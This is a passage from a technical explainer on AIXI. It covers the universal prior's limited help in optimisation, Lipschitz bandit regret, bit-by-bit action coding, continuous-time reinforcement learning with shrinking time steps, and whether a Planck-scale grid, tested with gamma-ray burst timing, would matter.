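The universal prior might provide some smoothness indirectly, because it gives more weight to simple reward rules, many of which are smooth. For example, if the first hundred rewards fit a simple polynomial, the prior gives more weight to rules that continue it. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) examine how much this helps in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. In their setting, an unknown function assigns a value to each of $N$ options, and a searcher tries one option after another until it finds the highest value.

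If every function is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat an option perform equally well on average. This is a "no free lunch" theorem. Everitt and colleagues instead give each function $f$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$ and prove that, for large enough $N$, some methods are better than others. A function with a single peak at the first option has a short description however large $N$ is, while a peak at a typical option takes about $\log_2N$ bits to specify. It therefore helps to try options with short descriptions first.

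The benefit is limited, because the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to $N$. OnlyOne-type functions, which the paper calls needle-in-a-haystack functions, are simple too. Describing one takes about $\log_2N$ bits for the position of the needle plus a constant, compared with at least $N$ bits for a typical random function. The universal prior therefore gives these functions at least some constant share $c$ of the weight of a uniform distribution over needles, however large $N$ becomes. Finding a needle takes $(N+1)/2$ tries on average, so the expected number of tries over all functions is at least

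$$c\cdot\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

If $c$ were 1/1,000, this would be 33 tries for 16-bit actions and about two million for 32-bit actions. The true constant could be far smaller. Another bound in the paper has a constant of around $2^{-100}$ for a 100-byte search program, and Everitt and colleagues say the growth it implies is mainly of theoretical importance. Their searcher also has to find the exact maximum, while AIXI stops looking for a needle once further search no longer seems worth the lost reward.

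A reward function can be simple to describe and still hard to optimise. Suppose the reward is $1-|a-a^*|$, which falls evenly on both sides of the best action, $a^*$. An agent that knows this shape can try action 0, receive $1-a^*$, work out $a^*$, and choose it on the second try. A needle at the same $a^*$ takes about as many bits to describe, but finding it can take 65,536 tries if actions are 16 bits long. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity is not a suitable measure of how hard a function is to optimise.

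### How fast an agent can learn a smooth reward

Research on Lipschitz bandits shows how fast an algorithm can learn when the smoothness of the rewards is known in advance. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) defines a version in which the algorithm is given the distance between any two actions and a guarantee that their average rewards differ by at most that distance, but not the rewards themselves. AIXI is given neither the distances nor the guarantee. The bandit problem is also easier because actions don't change the rewards available later, so there are no traps.

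The simplest method is to choose a grid and treat its $N$ points as separate slot machines. Over $T$ tries, rounding costs up to $TL/(2N)$, and finding the best point costs roughly $\sqrt{NT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A finer grid reduces the first cost but increases the second. For a million tries and $L=1$, the costs are as follows:

| Actions on the grid | Reward lost to rounding | Reward lost while learning | Total |
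|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 32,000 | 32,500 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 100,050 |

The best grid has around 100 points, and the right number grows as $T^{1/3}$. For actions with $d$ components, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives an explicit bound on the regret of this method:

$$12\,L^{d/(d+2)}\,T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}\sqrt{\ln T}.$$

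The regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ with one component and $T^{8/9}$ with seven. According to the lower bound quoted in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), no algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case.

With $L=1$, rewards between 0 and 1, and the lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles that Hutter has in mind, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.035 per cycle for one joint. For seven joints the bound is 4.8, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. So even a smooth reward may be too hard to learn in a lifetime if the agent has many joints to control and no other information.

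The formula also connects smooth rewards with OnlyOne. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound is below $T$ only if $T$ is greater than $L^d$. A needle of height 1 on a grid of $N$ points needs $L$ to be about $N$, because the reward must rise from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points. With one component ($d = 1$), the bound is therefore useless until the agent has made about $N$ tries, as in OnlyOne.

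*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) introduces the zooming algorithm, which can do better in easier cases by refining the grid only where rewards are high. Its regret also grows roughly as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, but $d$ now measures how much of the action space is nearly optimal. This $d$ is 0 for a reward with one sharp peak, such as $1-|a-a^*|$, so the regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. The algorithm doesn't need $d$ as an input.

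Compactness matters for learning as well as for the existence of a best action. *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2009) proves that some algorithm has regret growing more slowly than $T$ exactly when the action space is compact once we add any missing limit points. If there are infinitely many actions and any two are a distance of 1 apart, knowing the distances doesn't help, because one action's reward gives no information about another's. For the infinite set of actions $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \ldots$ together with 0, however, the theorem allows regret that grows only slightly faster than $\ln T$, because almost all the actions are close to 0.

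On the unit interval, the grid method's average reward approaches the best possible in every Lipschitz bandit. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies implies the same for a Bayesian agent whose countable class contains only such bandits, as long as its maxima exist. AIXI's class is too wide for this guarantee.

### Choosing an action one bit at a time

Another way to handle a large set of actions is to turn each action into a series of small choices. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) gives each action a code of $d$ bits and lets the agent choose one bit per cycle. With four actions, the agent first chooses between two pairs and then between the two actions in the chosen pair. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, the designer adds duplicates until it is, so five actions become eight.

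A layer of software between the agent and the environment collects the bits. After each of the first $d-1$ bits, it repeats the last observation and gives a reward of 0. After the last bit, it decodes the action, passes it to the environment, and returns the real percept. The agent now needs $d$ cycles per action, so its discount factor changes from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^{1/d}$. For 16-bit actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the new factor is about 0.99937, and the agent looks about 1,600 short cycles ahead instead of 100 long ones.

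Majeed and Hutter prove that this conversion is exact for any environment, including those that depend on the whole history. Under the best policy, the value of a partial code is the value of the best action whose code starts with those bits, times a power of $\gamma$ for the remaining delay. A nearly optimal policy for the binary problem is also nearly optimal for the original one. If the original environment is Markov, so is the binary one, provided the repeated observation includes the bits chosen so far.

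The method handles a continuous range of actions by keeping each action's binary digits up to a chosen precision. This rounds the actions as a grid would, so the exactness applies only to the rounded actions.

The main benefit is a smaller bound on the number of states the agent needs. Hutter had earlier proposed extreme state aggregation, which groups histories together if every action has nearly the same optimal value after each of them. The agent then bases its choice on the group instead of the full history. If each action's value can fall into $b$ intervals, there are up to $b^{|\mathcal A|}$ groups, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, Hutter's bound on the number of states is

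$$\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal A|},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. With binary choices the exponent falls to 2. The discount factor is closer to 1, which requires finer intervals, but this adds only a power of the code length. The bound becomes

$$\left(\frac{2}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\right)^{6},$$

where $n$ is $\log_2|\mathcal A|+1-\gamma$, rounded up to a whole number. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is 1% of the highest possible value, the two bounds compare as follows:

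| Precision of control | Number of actions | Bound on states, whole actions | Bound on states, binary choices | Most failures in OnlyOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | $10^{1{,}101}$ | $2.6\times10^{14}$ | 255 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | $10^{281{,}872}$ | $1.2\times10^{16}$ | 65,535 |

Even the smaller bounds are far too large for a practical table of states. Majeed and Hutter warn that any reasonable values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ give a huge number. They also assume that the agent already has a suitable way of grouping histories and leave learning one to other work.

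Binary choices don't reduce the number of failures in OnlyOne. The first 15 bits of a 16-bit action always earn a reward of 0, and a reward of 0 after the last bit rules out only that one code. To know whether the first bit should be 0 or 1, the agent has to find out whether the rewarded action is among the 32,768 that start with 0. In the worst case it still fails 65,535 times, which now takes more than a million short cycles. Planning isn't easier either, because a full expectimax search still has to consider all $2^{16}$ combinations of bits for each action.

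The choice of code doesn't affect the theorems, but Majeed and Hutter expect it to matter in practice. If the code is the action's position in the range, written in binary, the first bit selects the lower or upper half of the range and each later bit halves it again. Actions with the same first bits are then close together, so an agent facing a smooth reward can learn roughly which part of the range is good before it learns the details. But neighbouring actions can still have very different codes. The two in the middle of the range, 0111111111111111 and 1000000000000000, differ in every bit.

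A code can also include knowledge about which actions are worth trying. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) uses language models to convert many different sets of actions into a single small one. In a chess example, a model trained on games translates the agent's choices into moves by arithmetic decoding. With such a code, a move that the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes about two bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. An agent that tries short codes first will find a good move quickly if the model gives it a high probability, but will take longer than with equal-length codes if the model gives it a very low one.

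## What happens as the time step shrinks?

AIXI acts in discrete cycles, so to use it in a continuous-time world, a designer has to give each cycle a length of $D$ seconds and hold the action fixed until the cycle ends. A shorter cycle lets the agent react sooner, but it also reduces the effect of each action, which causes many learning algorithms to fail as $D$ approaches zero. AIXI avoids this failure because it compares actions exactly. It can use any positive $D$, provided the designer adjusts the rewards and the discount.

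### Rewards and discounts per second

If reward arrives at a steady rate of $r$ per second, a cycle of $D$ seconds should bring a reward of $rD$. A one-off reward keeps its size. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 reward per second for the energy it uses and gains 1 for fetching a cup, which takes five seconds. With cycles of 0.1 seconds, the energy penalty is 0.01 per cycle, or 0.5 for the trip. If the designer shortens the cycle to a millisecond but leaves the penalty at 0.01 per cycle, the penalty for the trip rises to 50, and the robot gets more reward by staying where it is.

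An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle looks about 100 cycles ahead. That is 10 seconds if a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, but only 0.1 seconds if it lasts a millisecond. To keep the horizon fixed in seconds, the factor has to be $e^{-\rho D}$, where $D$ is the cycle length in seconds and $\rho$ is the discount rate per second. With $\rho=0.1$, the agent looks about 10 seconds ahead at either cycle length, and the factor is 0.99 for the longer cycle and 0.9999 for the shorter one. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, scale rewards and discounts in this way. A fixed lifetime needs rescaling too, since Hutter's $2^{32}$ cycles last 136 years at one cycle per second but only 50 days at one per millisecond.

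Under a power-law discount, the horizon in seconds does not depend on the cycle length $D$. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, the effective horizon in cycle $k$ is $k$ cycles. An agent that is $t$ seconds old is in cycle $k=t/D$, so it looks $t/D$ cycles ahead, or $t$ seconds. An hour-old agent looks an hour ahead whether its cycles last a second or a microsecond. The start of life is an exception because the first cycle carries half of the lifetime's weight however short it is. A designer who shortens the cycle should therefore start the count at a fixed age, such as one second.

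### What a coarse step costs

A simple control problem shows how much an agent loses by holding its actions. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a report for the US Air Force, uses an agent that sets the velocity $u$ of a point at position $x$. The reward per second is $-x^2-u^2$, so the agent should bring the point to 0 without moving it too fast. With no discount, the best velocity in continuous time is $-x$, and the best total reward is $-x^2$. If the agent has to hold each velocity for $D$ seconds, solving the problem gives a best total of

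$$-x^2\sqrt{1+\frac{D^2}{12}}.$$

The loss is 4% with a step of one second and 0.04% with a step of 0.1 seconds. Shortening the step to a millisecond therefore gains almost nothing here.

An agent that knows its environment never loses by halving the step, because it can take every action twice. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) finds the same tendency in learned policies: its agents stayed further from their targets, on average, as the step grew. For a fixed policy in a smooth, deterministic world, Tallec and colleagues prove that the path with held actions differs from the continuous path by at most

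$$D\,\frac{C}{K}\,e^{Kt}$$

after $t$ seconds, where $C$ and $K$ depend on the environment and the policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to $D$, but it can be large where small differences grow quickly. With $K=1$ and $t=10$, the exponential factor alone is about 22,000.

Sometimes there is a best policy for every positive time step but none in continuous time. Suppose the point can move only at a speed of 1 to the left or right, and the reward per second is $-x^2$. With a time step of $D$, an agent that starts at 0 can alternate between the two directions, stay within $D$ of 0, and lose $D^2/3$ per second. Shorter steps reduce the loss towards zero, but no path that always moves at a speed of 1 can stay at 0. As with the agent that kept postponing its holiday, the policies keep getting better but have no best policy as their limit. AIXI doesn't have this problem as long as $D$ is positive.

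### Why the difference between actions vanishes

Let $V(s)$ be the best value obtainable from state $s$, and let $F(s,a)$ be the rate at which action $a$ changes the state. If the agent takes action $a$ for $D$ seconds and acts optimally afterwards, it gets approximately

$$Q_D(s,a)\approx r(s,a)\,D+e^{-\rho D}\,V\big(s+F(s,a)D\big).$$

For small $D$, $e^{-\rho D}$ is close to $1-\rho D$, and the value of the new state is close to $V(s)+V'(s)F(s,a)D$. Multiplying out and dropping terms in $D^2$ gives

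$$Q_D(s,a)\approx V(s)+D\,\big[r(s,a)+V'(s)F(s,a)-\rho V(s)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every action. Everything that depends on the action is multiplied by $D$, so halving the step halves the difference between any two actions.

In Baird's problem, the bracket equals $-(x+u)^2$. At $x=1$ the best velocity is $-1$, and standing still for one step instead adds a penalty of $D$. This penalty is 0.1 for a step of 0.1 seconds and 0.001 for a step of one millisecond, while the total penalty for the whole journey is about 1 in either case.

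Suppose the agent has learned each $Q_D$ with an error of up to 0.01. With a step of 0.1 seconds, it still ranks the best velocity above standing still, because the two errors add up to at most 0.02. With a step of a millisecond, even moving away from the target at a speed of 1 lowers $Q_D$ by only 0.004. The errors can exceed this difference, so the agent may prefer the wrong direction.

This derivation requires $V$ to be smooth. Tallec and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to swing a pendulum upright. From some positions the agent can do so directly, while from others it must first swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed. The value jumps at the boundary between these positions, so even a very short action can make a large difference there.

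### Learning algorithms with small steps

Q-learning, a widely used learning method, stores an estimate of $Q$ for each state and action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Baird concluded that it is impractical with small steps and "theoretically impossible" in continuous time. His alternative, advantage updating, stores $V$, the value of the best action, separately from the advantage, $(Q-V)/D$. Dividing by $D$ keeps the differences between actions the same size as $D$ shrinks.

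Baird trained 100 copies of each algorithm on his control problem until their average error in the policy was below 0.001. They needed the following numbers of steps:

| Length of step (s) | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.000001 | 10,524,463 (10 copies) | 216 |

Q-learning needed about $10/D$ steps, while the number for advantage updating hardly changed. But Baird drew a new random position at every step. An agent with one unbroken life couldn't learn the problem in 216 one-microsecond steps, because the point would hardly have moved. The experiment shows how well the algorithm uses its data, but not how long a real agent would need to collect it.

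Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, found the same contrast in a continuous-time game. Advantage updating converged at every step length, but Q-learning stopped converging when the steps became small.

Tallec and colleagues turned Baird's informal argument into a theorem and tested it on neural networks. They compared a version of advantage updating with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. Their algorithm was fairly robust to the step length on three tasks, which were balancing a pendulum and walking with a two-legged and a four-legged body. DDPG got worse with smaller steps on the four-legged task and on a running task called Half-Cheetah, and its results became more variable on the pendulum. The new algorithm was not clearly robust on Half-Cheetah either, possibly because that task allows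 several distinct ways of moving, so its value function has jumps. Results on the fifth task were too noisy to show any effect. The evidence supports the theorem, but removing the known cause of sensitivity to the step length did not remove the sensitivity completely.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the stored numbers, also needs rescaling. Tallec and colleagues prove that it has to shrink in proportion to $D$. If it shrinks more slowly, the numbers can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time. If it shrinks faster, they stay at their starting values.

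Random exploration can also disappear. Suppose a robot moves left or right at one metre per second and picks the direction at random in every cycle. The random choices largely cancel out, so after a second the robot is typically about $\sqrt D$ metres from where it started. That is 32 centimetres for steps of 0.1 seconds and 3 centimetres for steps of a millisecond, so with very short steps the robot sees almost nothing new. Tallec and colleagues avoid this by using random disturbances that persist for a fixed time in seconds. Thompson sampling follows each sampled policy for a full effective horizon, so it also avoids the problem if the designer fixes that horizon in seconds.

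Jia and Zhou (2022), in *q-Learning in Continuous Time*, define the rescaled advantage without first dividing time into steps. They consider an agent that takes action $a$ for a short time $\Delta t$ and then follows its usual policy. The "little q" is the rate at which this changes the value:

$$q(t,x,a)=\lim_{\Delta t\to0}\frac{Q_{\Delta t}(t,x,a)-J(t,x)}{\Delta t},$$

where $J(t,x)$ is the value of the usual policy at time $t$ in state $x$. To learn $q$, their algorithms use a running total: the discounted value of the current state, plus all discounted rewards so far, minus the discounted $q$ of the actions taken. If $q$ is right, this total neither rises nor falls on average, even if a different policy generated the data. The theory covers noisy systems, but it assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the state follows a diffusion, a smooth drift with continuous random noise.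 Most of it concerns a task with a fixed end, though Jia and Zhou extend it to tasks that continue indefinitely.

Researchers are still working on the remaining difficulties. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) addresses the discount factor. Convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on each full round of updates multiplying the error by at most this factor. At 0.99, halving the error can take 69 rounds, and at 0.9999 it can take 6,931. The paper shows that the guarantees needn't deteriorate if the world follows a sufficiently regular random process. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) extends the theory of the advantage rate to unbounded states and actions. According to *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026), no continuous-time counterpart of Q-learning could yet learn from recorded single steps without also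 learning a separate value function.

### Why this does not defeat AIXI

AIXI calculates the value of each action from the programs that fit its history, not from stored estimates of $Q$. It chooses the action with the highest value, whether the difference is 1 or one millionth. The actions become tied only at $D=0$, where AIXI isn't defined.

AIXI's beliefs can still be wrong, but the prediction error caused by a wrong law of motion usually shrinks with the time step. If an agent overestimates by 10% how fast its actions move the point, its estimate of the movement in one cycle is 10% too high, whatever the length of the cycle. The error and the difference between actions are both proportional to $D$, so their ratio stays the same as the step shrinks. AIXI's class also contains worlds in which something jumps at every cycle, however short the cycles are. This argument doesn't apply to those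 worlds, but the differences between actions needn't shrink in them either.

Solomonoff's bound on squared errors becomes less informative as cycles get shorter. Suppose a sensor clicks once per second on average, and the agent expects two clicks per second. With cycles of $D$ seconds, its probability of a click is wrong by about $D$ in each cycle, so the squared errors for "click" and "no click" add up to about $2D^2$ per cycle, or $2D$ per second. For a world of complexity 1,000 bits, the bound is 693, which allows this mistake to continue for four days with millisecond cycles and for 11 years with microsecond cycles.

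Log loss gives a much better guarantee. The universal prior assigns every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability, up to a constant factor, so the agent's total extra log loss is at most about $K(\mu)\ln2$, again 693 nats. Expecting two clicks per second instead of one adds about 0.31 nats of log loss per second for any small $D$, so AIXI can make this mistake for at most about 38 minutes in total. The program for the world must also specify $D$, but a round number such as 0.001 adds only a few bits. As before, these bounds cover only the consequences of the actions AIXI takes.

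A program that approximates AIXI does face the problem of small differences. If it estimates values by averaging independent random simulations, cutting the step from 0.1 seconds to a millisecond makes the differences 100 times smaller, so it needs about 10,000 times as many simulations to detect them. Looking 10 seconds ahead also takes 10,000 cycles instead of 100. AIXI's definition doesn't account for this extra computation.

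### Longer actions and cycles triggered by events

Holding each action for many steps can keep the differences between actions large. For example, a robot could read its sensors every millisecond but change its action only every 0.1 seconds. For AIXI, each cycle would then last 0.1 seconds and each percept would contain 100 readings, and the set of percepts would still be finite. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) mentions repeated actions as a known way to make some learning signals less noisy. However, holding actions for longer makes the agent slower to react. A robot that moves at one metre per second and holds each action for a second can travel a metre before it is able to respond to an obstacle.

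The designer could also let events determine when a cycle ends. A new cycle might start when a sensor reading changes by a set amount, or when an alarm set by the agent goes off. AIXI's definition doesn't require cycles of equal length, but the percept should include a clock reading. Otherwise the agent may be unable to tell whether its last ten cycles took a second or an hour. If an alarm always goes off after at most 10 seconds and the clock reports the time since the last event to the nearest millisecond, the set of percepts stays finite.

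With events, the number of cycles no longer measures time, so a discount per cycle would make the agent more short-sighted whenever events came quickly. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) raises a similar objection to learning algorithms that assume a fixed step. Instead of discounting per cycle, the designer can multiply each reward by $e^{-\rho t}$, where $t$ is the sum of the clock readings so far.

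This works only if events can't pile up. Suppose a ball bounces for one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, and each bounce starts a cycle. Infinitely many cycles pass within two seconds, so the agent never gets to the third second. Even a very large but finite number of quick events is a problem for an infinite future, because two histories can agree for a million cycles and still differ in almost all of their discounted reward. The value is then not continuous, and continuity was the condition that guaranteed a best policy. A minimum time between events, such as a millisecond, solves both problems but brings back a smallest time step.

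### Known dynamics and the missing universal agent

If the agent knows how the world behaves, it can plan without any step. In the approximation for $Q_D$ above, the best action must have the value $V(s)$, so the largest value of the bracket is zero:

$$\rho V(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+V'(s)F(s,a)\big].$$

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of expectimax. In Baird's problem $\rho$ is 0. Substituting $V(x)=-x^2$ turns the bracket into $-(x+u)^2$, whose maximum is 0 at $u=-x$, so the equation holds. For noisy worlds the equation also includes a term with the second derivative of $V$. Jia and Zhou describe conditions under which the solution to this equation is the best achievable value.

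The equation has no counterpart of the universal prior, which AIXI needs because it isn't given the dynamics. Hutter defines AIXI only for numbered cycles, and none of the continuous-time methods above is universal. They assume that the agent can see the world's state and that the law of motion is fairly smooth, whereas AIXI's class includes worlds that depend on the whole history. They also don't show that AIXI's behaviour converges to a limit as $D$ approaches zero.

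A universal agent in continuous time would also need a rule for simultaneous reactions. Suppose the agent presses a button exactly when a lamp is on, and the lamp is on exactly when nobody is pressing the button. If both react instantly, no state of the lamp and the button is consistent. With cycles, the lamp alternates between on and off. A short delay would also solve the problem in continuous time by making each reaction come after its cause, which is part of what a cycle does.

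### When the world does not wait

In Hutter's model the environment waits while the agent computes. This assumption is harder to satisfy when cycles are shorter, because a robot with one-millisecond cycles has only a millisecond to choose each action. AIXI needs unlimited computation. Even the resource-limited AIXI$tl$ takes on the order of $t\cdot2^l$ operations per cycle, where $l$ is the maximum length of a program in bits and $t$ is the time allowed for each program. For $l=100$ and just one operation per program, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 40,000 years.

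In the real world, the situation changes while the agent is thinking. If Baird's agent leaves the point standing at $x=1$ for a second while it decides what to do, it loses 1, as much as it would lose over the whole journey.

The designer can include a fixed delay in AIXI's model by treating it as part of the environment, so that an action chosen in one cycle takes effect in the next. But if harder decisions take longer, the result depends on the agent's internal computation as well as on its history and action. An environment in AIXI's class does not take that computation as input.

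In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) criticise Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence for ignoring physical time, so that a very slow agent can get the same score as a very fast one. They propose a timed test that presents one environment after another. The first environment lasts a microsecond, and each later one lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. The environments become more complex when the agent earns positive rewards and simpler when it earns negative ones. The final score is the average over all environments.

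Rewards range from $-1$ to 1, and random behaviour earns 0 on average. An agent that needs a second per action can't act in the first 35 environments, so it scores 0 in each. In five minutes it completes 46 environments, and even if it earned the maximum reward in the other 11, it would average only 0.24. After a day, its highest possible average rises to about 0.42. The test therefore puts slow agents at a disadvantage, though less so the longer it runs.

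The score also must not reward an agent for acting quickly, getting lucky and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of the agent's actions the longer it has been idle. If it makes 20 moves in the first five seconds of a ten-second environment and then stops, only the first ten count. If it stops after a single lucky move, that move doesn't count and it scores 0.

In this test, as in chess with a clock, thinking uses up time but the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also consider letting the environment keep sending percepts and rewards while the agent does nothing, which would be closer to a robot's situation. They look for alternatives because somebody would have to choose how often percepts arrive, and a rate that suits humans might not suit a much faster or slower agent.

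## Would a smallest length or time in physics settle the matter?

A smallest length or time would not settle whether AIXI suits our world. The state of the world affects AIXI only through the distribution over percepts, which can be computable even if the world is continuous and uncomputable even if it is discrete.

A smallest length and time can still seem to make AIXI's assumptions hold exactly. If space consists of cells of a fixed size, each with finitely many possible states, and time advances in ticks, then the world works like a computer and the continuous quantities in physics textbooks are approximations. The usual candidates for the size of the cell and the tick are the Planck length and the Planck time.

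### The Planck length and time

The two units come from the constants of gravity ($G$), quantum mechanics ($\hbar$) and relativity ($c$, the speed of light):

$$\ell_P=\sqrt{\frac{\hbar G}{c^3}}\approx1.6\times10^{-35}\text{ m},\qquad t_P=\frac{\ell_P}{c}\approx5.4\times10^{-44}\text{ s}.$$

*Physics on Smallest Scales* (2012) points out that the Planck length is the only natural length the three constants can form. A proton is about $10^{20}$ Planck lengths across.

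The Planck length marks the scale at which quantum mechanics and gravity should both matter, and physicists have no tested theory for that scale. Calculating this length doesn't show that space comes in units of it. The same constants give a Planck mass of about 22 micrograms, roughly that of a fine grain of sand, and masses don't come in multiples of that amount.

Even if time advanced in Planck ticks, a tick would be too short to be a useful AIXI cycle. The agent would have to choose about $2\times10^{43}$ actions per second, and the lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles that Hutter has in mind would last only $2\times10^{-34}$ seconds. The designer would still have to choose a practical cycle length, and the world would never reset.

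### A limit on resolution is not a grid

One argument for a smallest length concerns measurement. To see details of size $\lambda$, an observer needs light with a wavelength of $\lambda$ or less. Light of a shorter wavelength carries more energy, and energy curves space. A photon of wavelength $\lambda$ disturbs positions by roughly $\ell_P^2/\lambda$ through its gravity, so the total uncertainty is about

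$$\Delta x\approx\lambda+\frac{\ell_P^2}{\lambda}.$$

The uncertainty is smallest at $\lambda=\ell_P$, where it equals $2\ell_P$, and grows again at shorter wavelengths. *Physics on Smallest Scales* therefore describes the smallest length as a limit on the resolution of space-time, and adds that its true value could lie anywhere between the Planck scale and $10^{-19}$ metres.

The argument implies a limit on how precisely anyone can locate an object, but that limit doesn't restrict where the object can be. Similarly, objects don't have to sit at whole millimetres just because a camera can't show details smaller than a millimetre.

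A smallest length would, however, make the difference between continuous and discrete less sharp. In the earlier microphone example, 8,000 values per second determined the whole continuous signal. Similarly, a field with no detail below a certain length could be fully described by its values at separate points, and the physicist Achim Kempf has proposed that space-time is both continuous and discrete in this sense. But any sufficiently fine set of points would work, so nature doesn't have to contain a particular grid.

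Theories of quantum gravity use a smallest length in different ways. Sabine Hossenfelder's 2013 review of minimal-length scenarios covers thought experiments like the one above, string theory, and loop quantum gravity, the last of which allows areas and volumes to take only certain values. *Quantum gravity phenomenology at the dawn of the multi-messenger era* (2021) also lists causal set theory, which replaces continuous space-time with separate events, and notes that the smallest length could be larger than the Planck length. Hossenfelder's *Interpretation of Quantum Field Theories with a Minimal Length Scale* discusses models in which the smallest length suppresses the contributions of extremely short waves.

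All of these theories have to deal with relativity. A moving observer measures shorter distances, so two observers moving relative to each other would normally disagree about the spacing of a grid. Either one state of motion is special, or the laws of relativity need changing. Causal set theory avoids the problem by scattering its events at random, with the same average density for every observer.

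### Looking for a grid with gamma rays

If a grid singles out one state of motion, it may affect the speed of light. On a row of points with spacing $a$, each linked to its neighbours as if by springs, a wave with $k$ radians of phase per metre travels at a speed of

$$v=c\cos\frac{ka}{2}\approx c\left(1-\frac{k^2a^2}{8}\right).$$

For light, $k$ is proportional to the photon's energy $E$. If $a$ is the Planck length, then $ka=E/E_P$, where $E_P$ is the Planck energy, about $1.22\times10^{19}$ GeV (billion electronvolts). High-energy photons would therefore travel slightly more slowly than low-energy ones.

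Astronomers test a more general formula,

$$v\approx c\left[1-\frac{n+1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{E_{QG}}\right)^n\right],$$

with $n=1$ for a linear effect and $n=2$ for a quadratic one. The unknown energy $E_{QG}$ sets the strength of the effect, and a higher $E_{QG}$ means a weaker effect. Gamma-ray bursts are good for this test because they are short, energetic and billions of light-years away, which gives a small difference in speed time to build up into a measurable delay.

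The Fermi space telescope observed such a burst, GRB 090510, in 2009. According to *Minimal-length kinematics of coherent light and a proposed two-color vacuum chronoscopy* (2026), a 31 GeV photon arrived within 0.829 seconds of the low-energy light. A linear effect at $E_{QG}=E_P$ would have delayed it by about 1.17 seconds. In 2013, Vlasios Vasileiou and colleagues analyzed the Fermi data more fully and obtained a stronger limit.

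In 2022 the LHAASO observatory in China recorded more than 64,000 photons with energies of 0.2 to 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts) from a much brighter burst, GRB 221009A. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, sorted these photons into ten energy groups and found no significant delay between them. Piran and Ofengeim (2023), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A*, had already reached similar limits from the public data.

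Hua, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A*, added photons of up to 13 TeV. They looked for the value of $E_{QG}$ that made the burst's profile in time sharpest once they had removed the corresponding delays. The following table gives the lowest values of $E_{QG}$ that each analysis allows, in units of the Planck energy, if high-energy light is slower:

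| Analysis | Burst | Linear effect | Quadratic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileiou and colleagues | GRB 090510 | 7.6 | $1.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| Piran and Ofengeim | GRB 221009A | 5.9 | $5.8\times10^{-8}$ |
| Cao and colleagues | GRB 221009A | 8.2 | $5.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Hua and colleagues | GRB 221009A | 17 | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |

The limit from Hua and colleagues is the strongest, but their method is sensitive to the width of the time bins and assumes that the source emitted light of all energies in the same pattern. The other three analyses also exclude a linear effect at the Planck energy, so the exclusion doesn't depend on this limit.

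However, the row of points above produces a quadratic effect, with $E_{QG}=\sqrt{12}\,E_P\approx3.5\,E_P$. The limits on quadratic effects are tens of millions of times too weak to rule this out. A 10 TeV photon from GRB 221009A would arrive only about $6\times10^{-15}$ seconds late. The limit from Cao and colleagues excludes such a row only if its spacing is more than about 60 million Planck lengths, or $10^{-27}$ metres.

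Newer results haven't changed this. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3*, report photons of up to 3,700 TeV from a binary star system about 29,000 light-years away. If high-energy photons travelled faster than ordinary light, they could decay on the way. The observed spectrum shows no such loss, so $E_{QG}$ for a quadratic effect must be above 1% of the Planck energy. This limit is far stronger than those from arrival times, but it doesn't apply to the simple grid, which slows light down.

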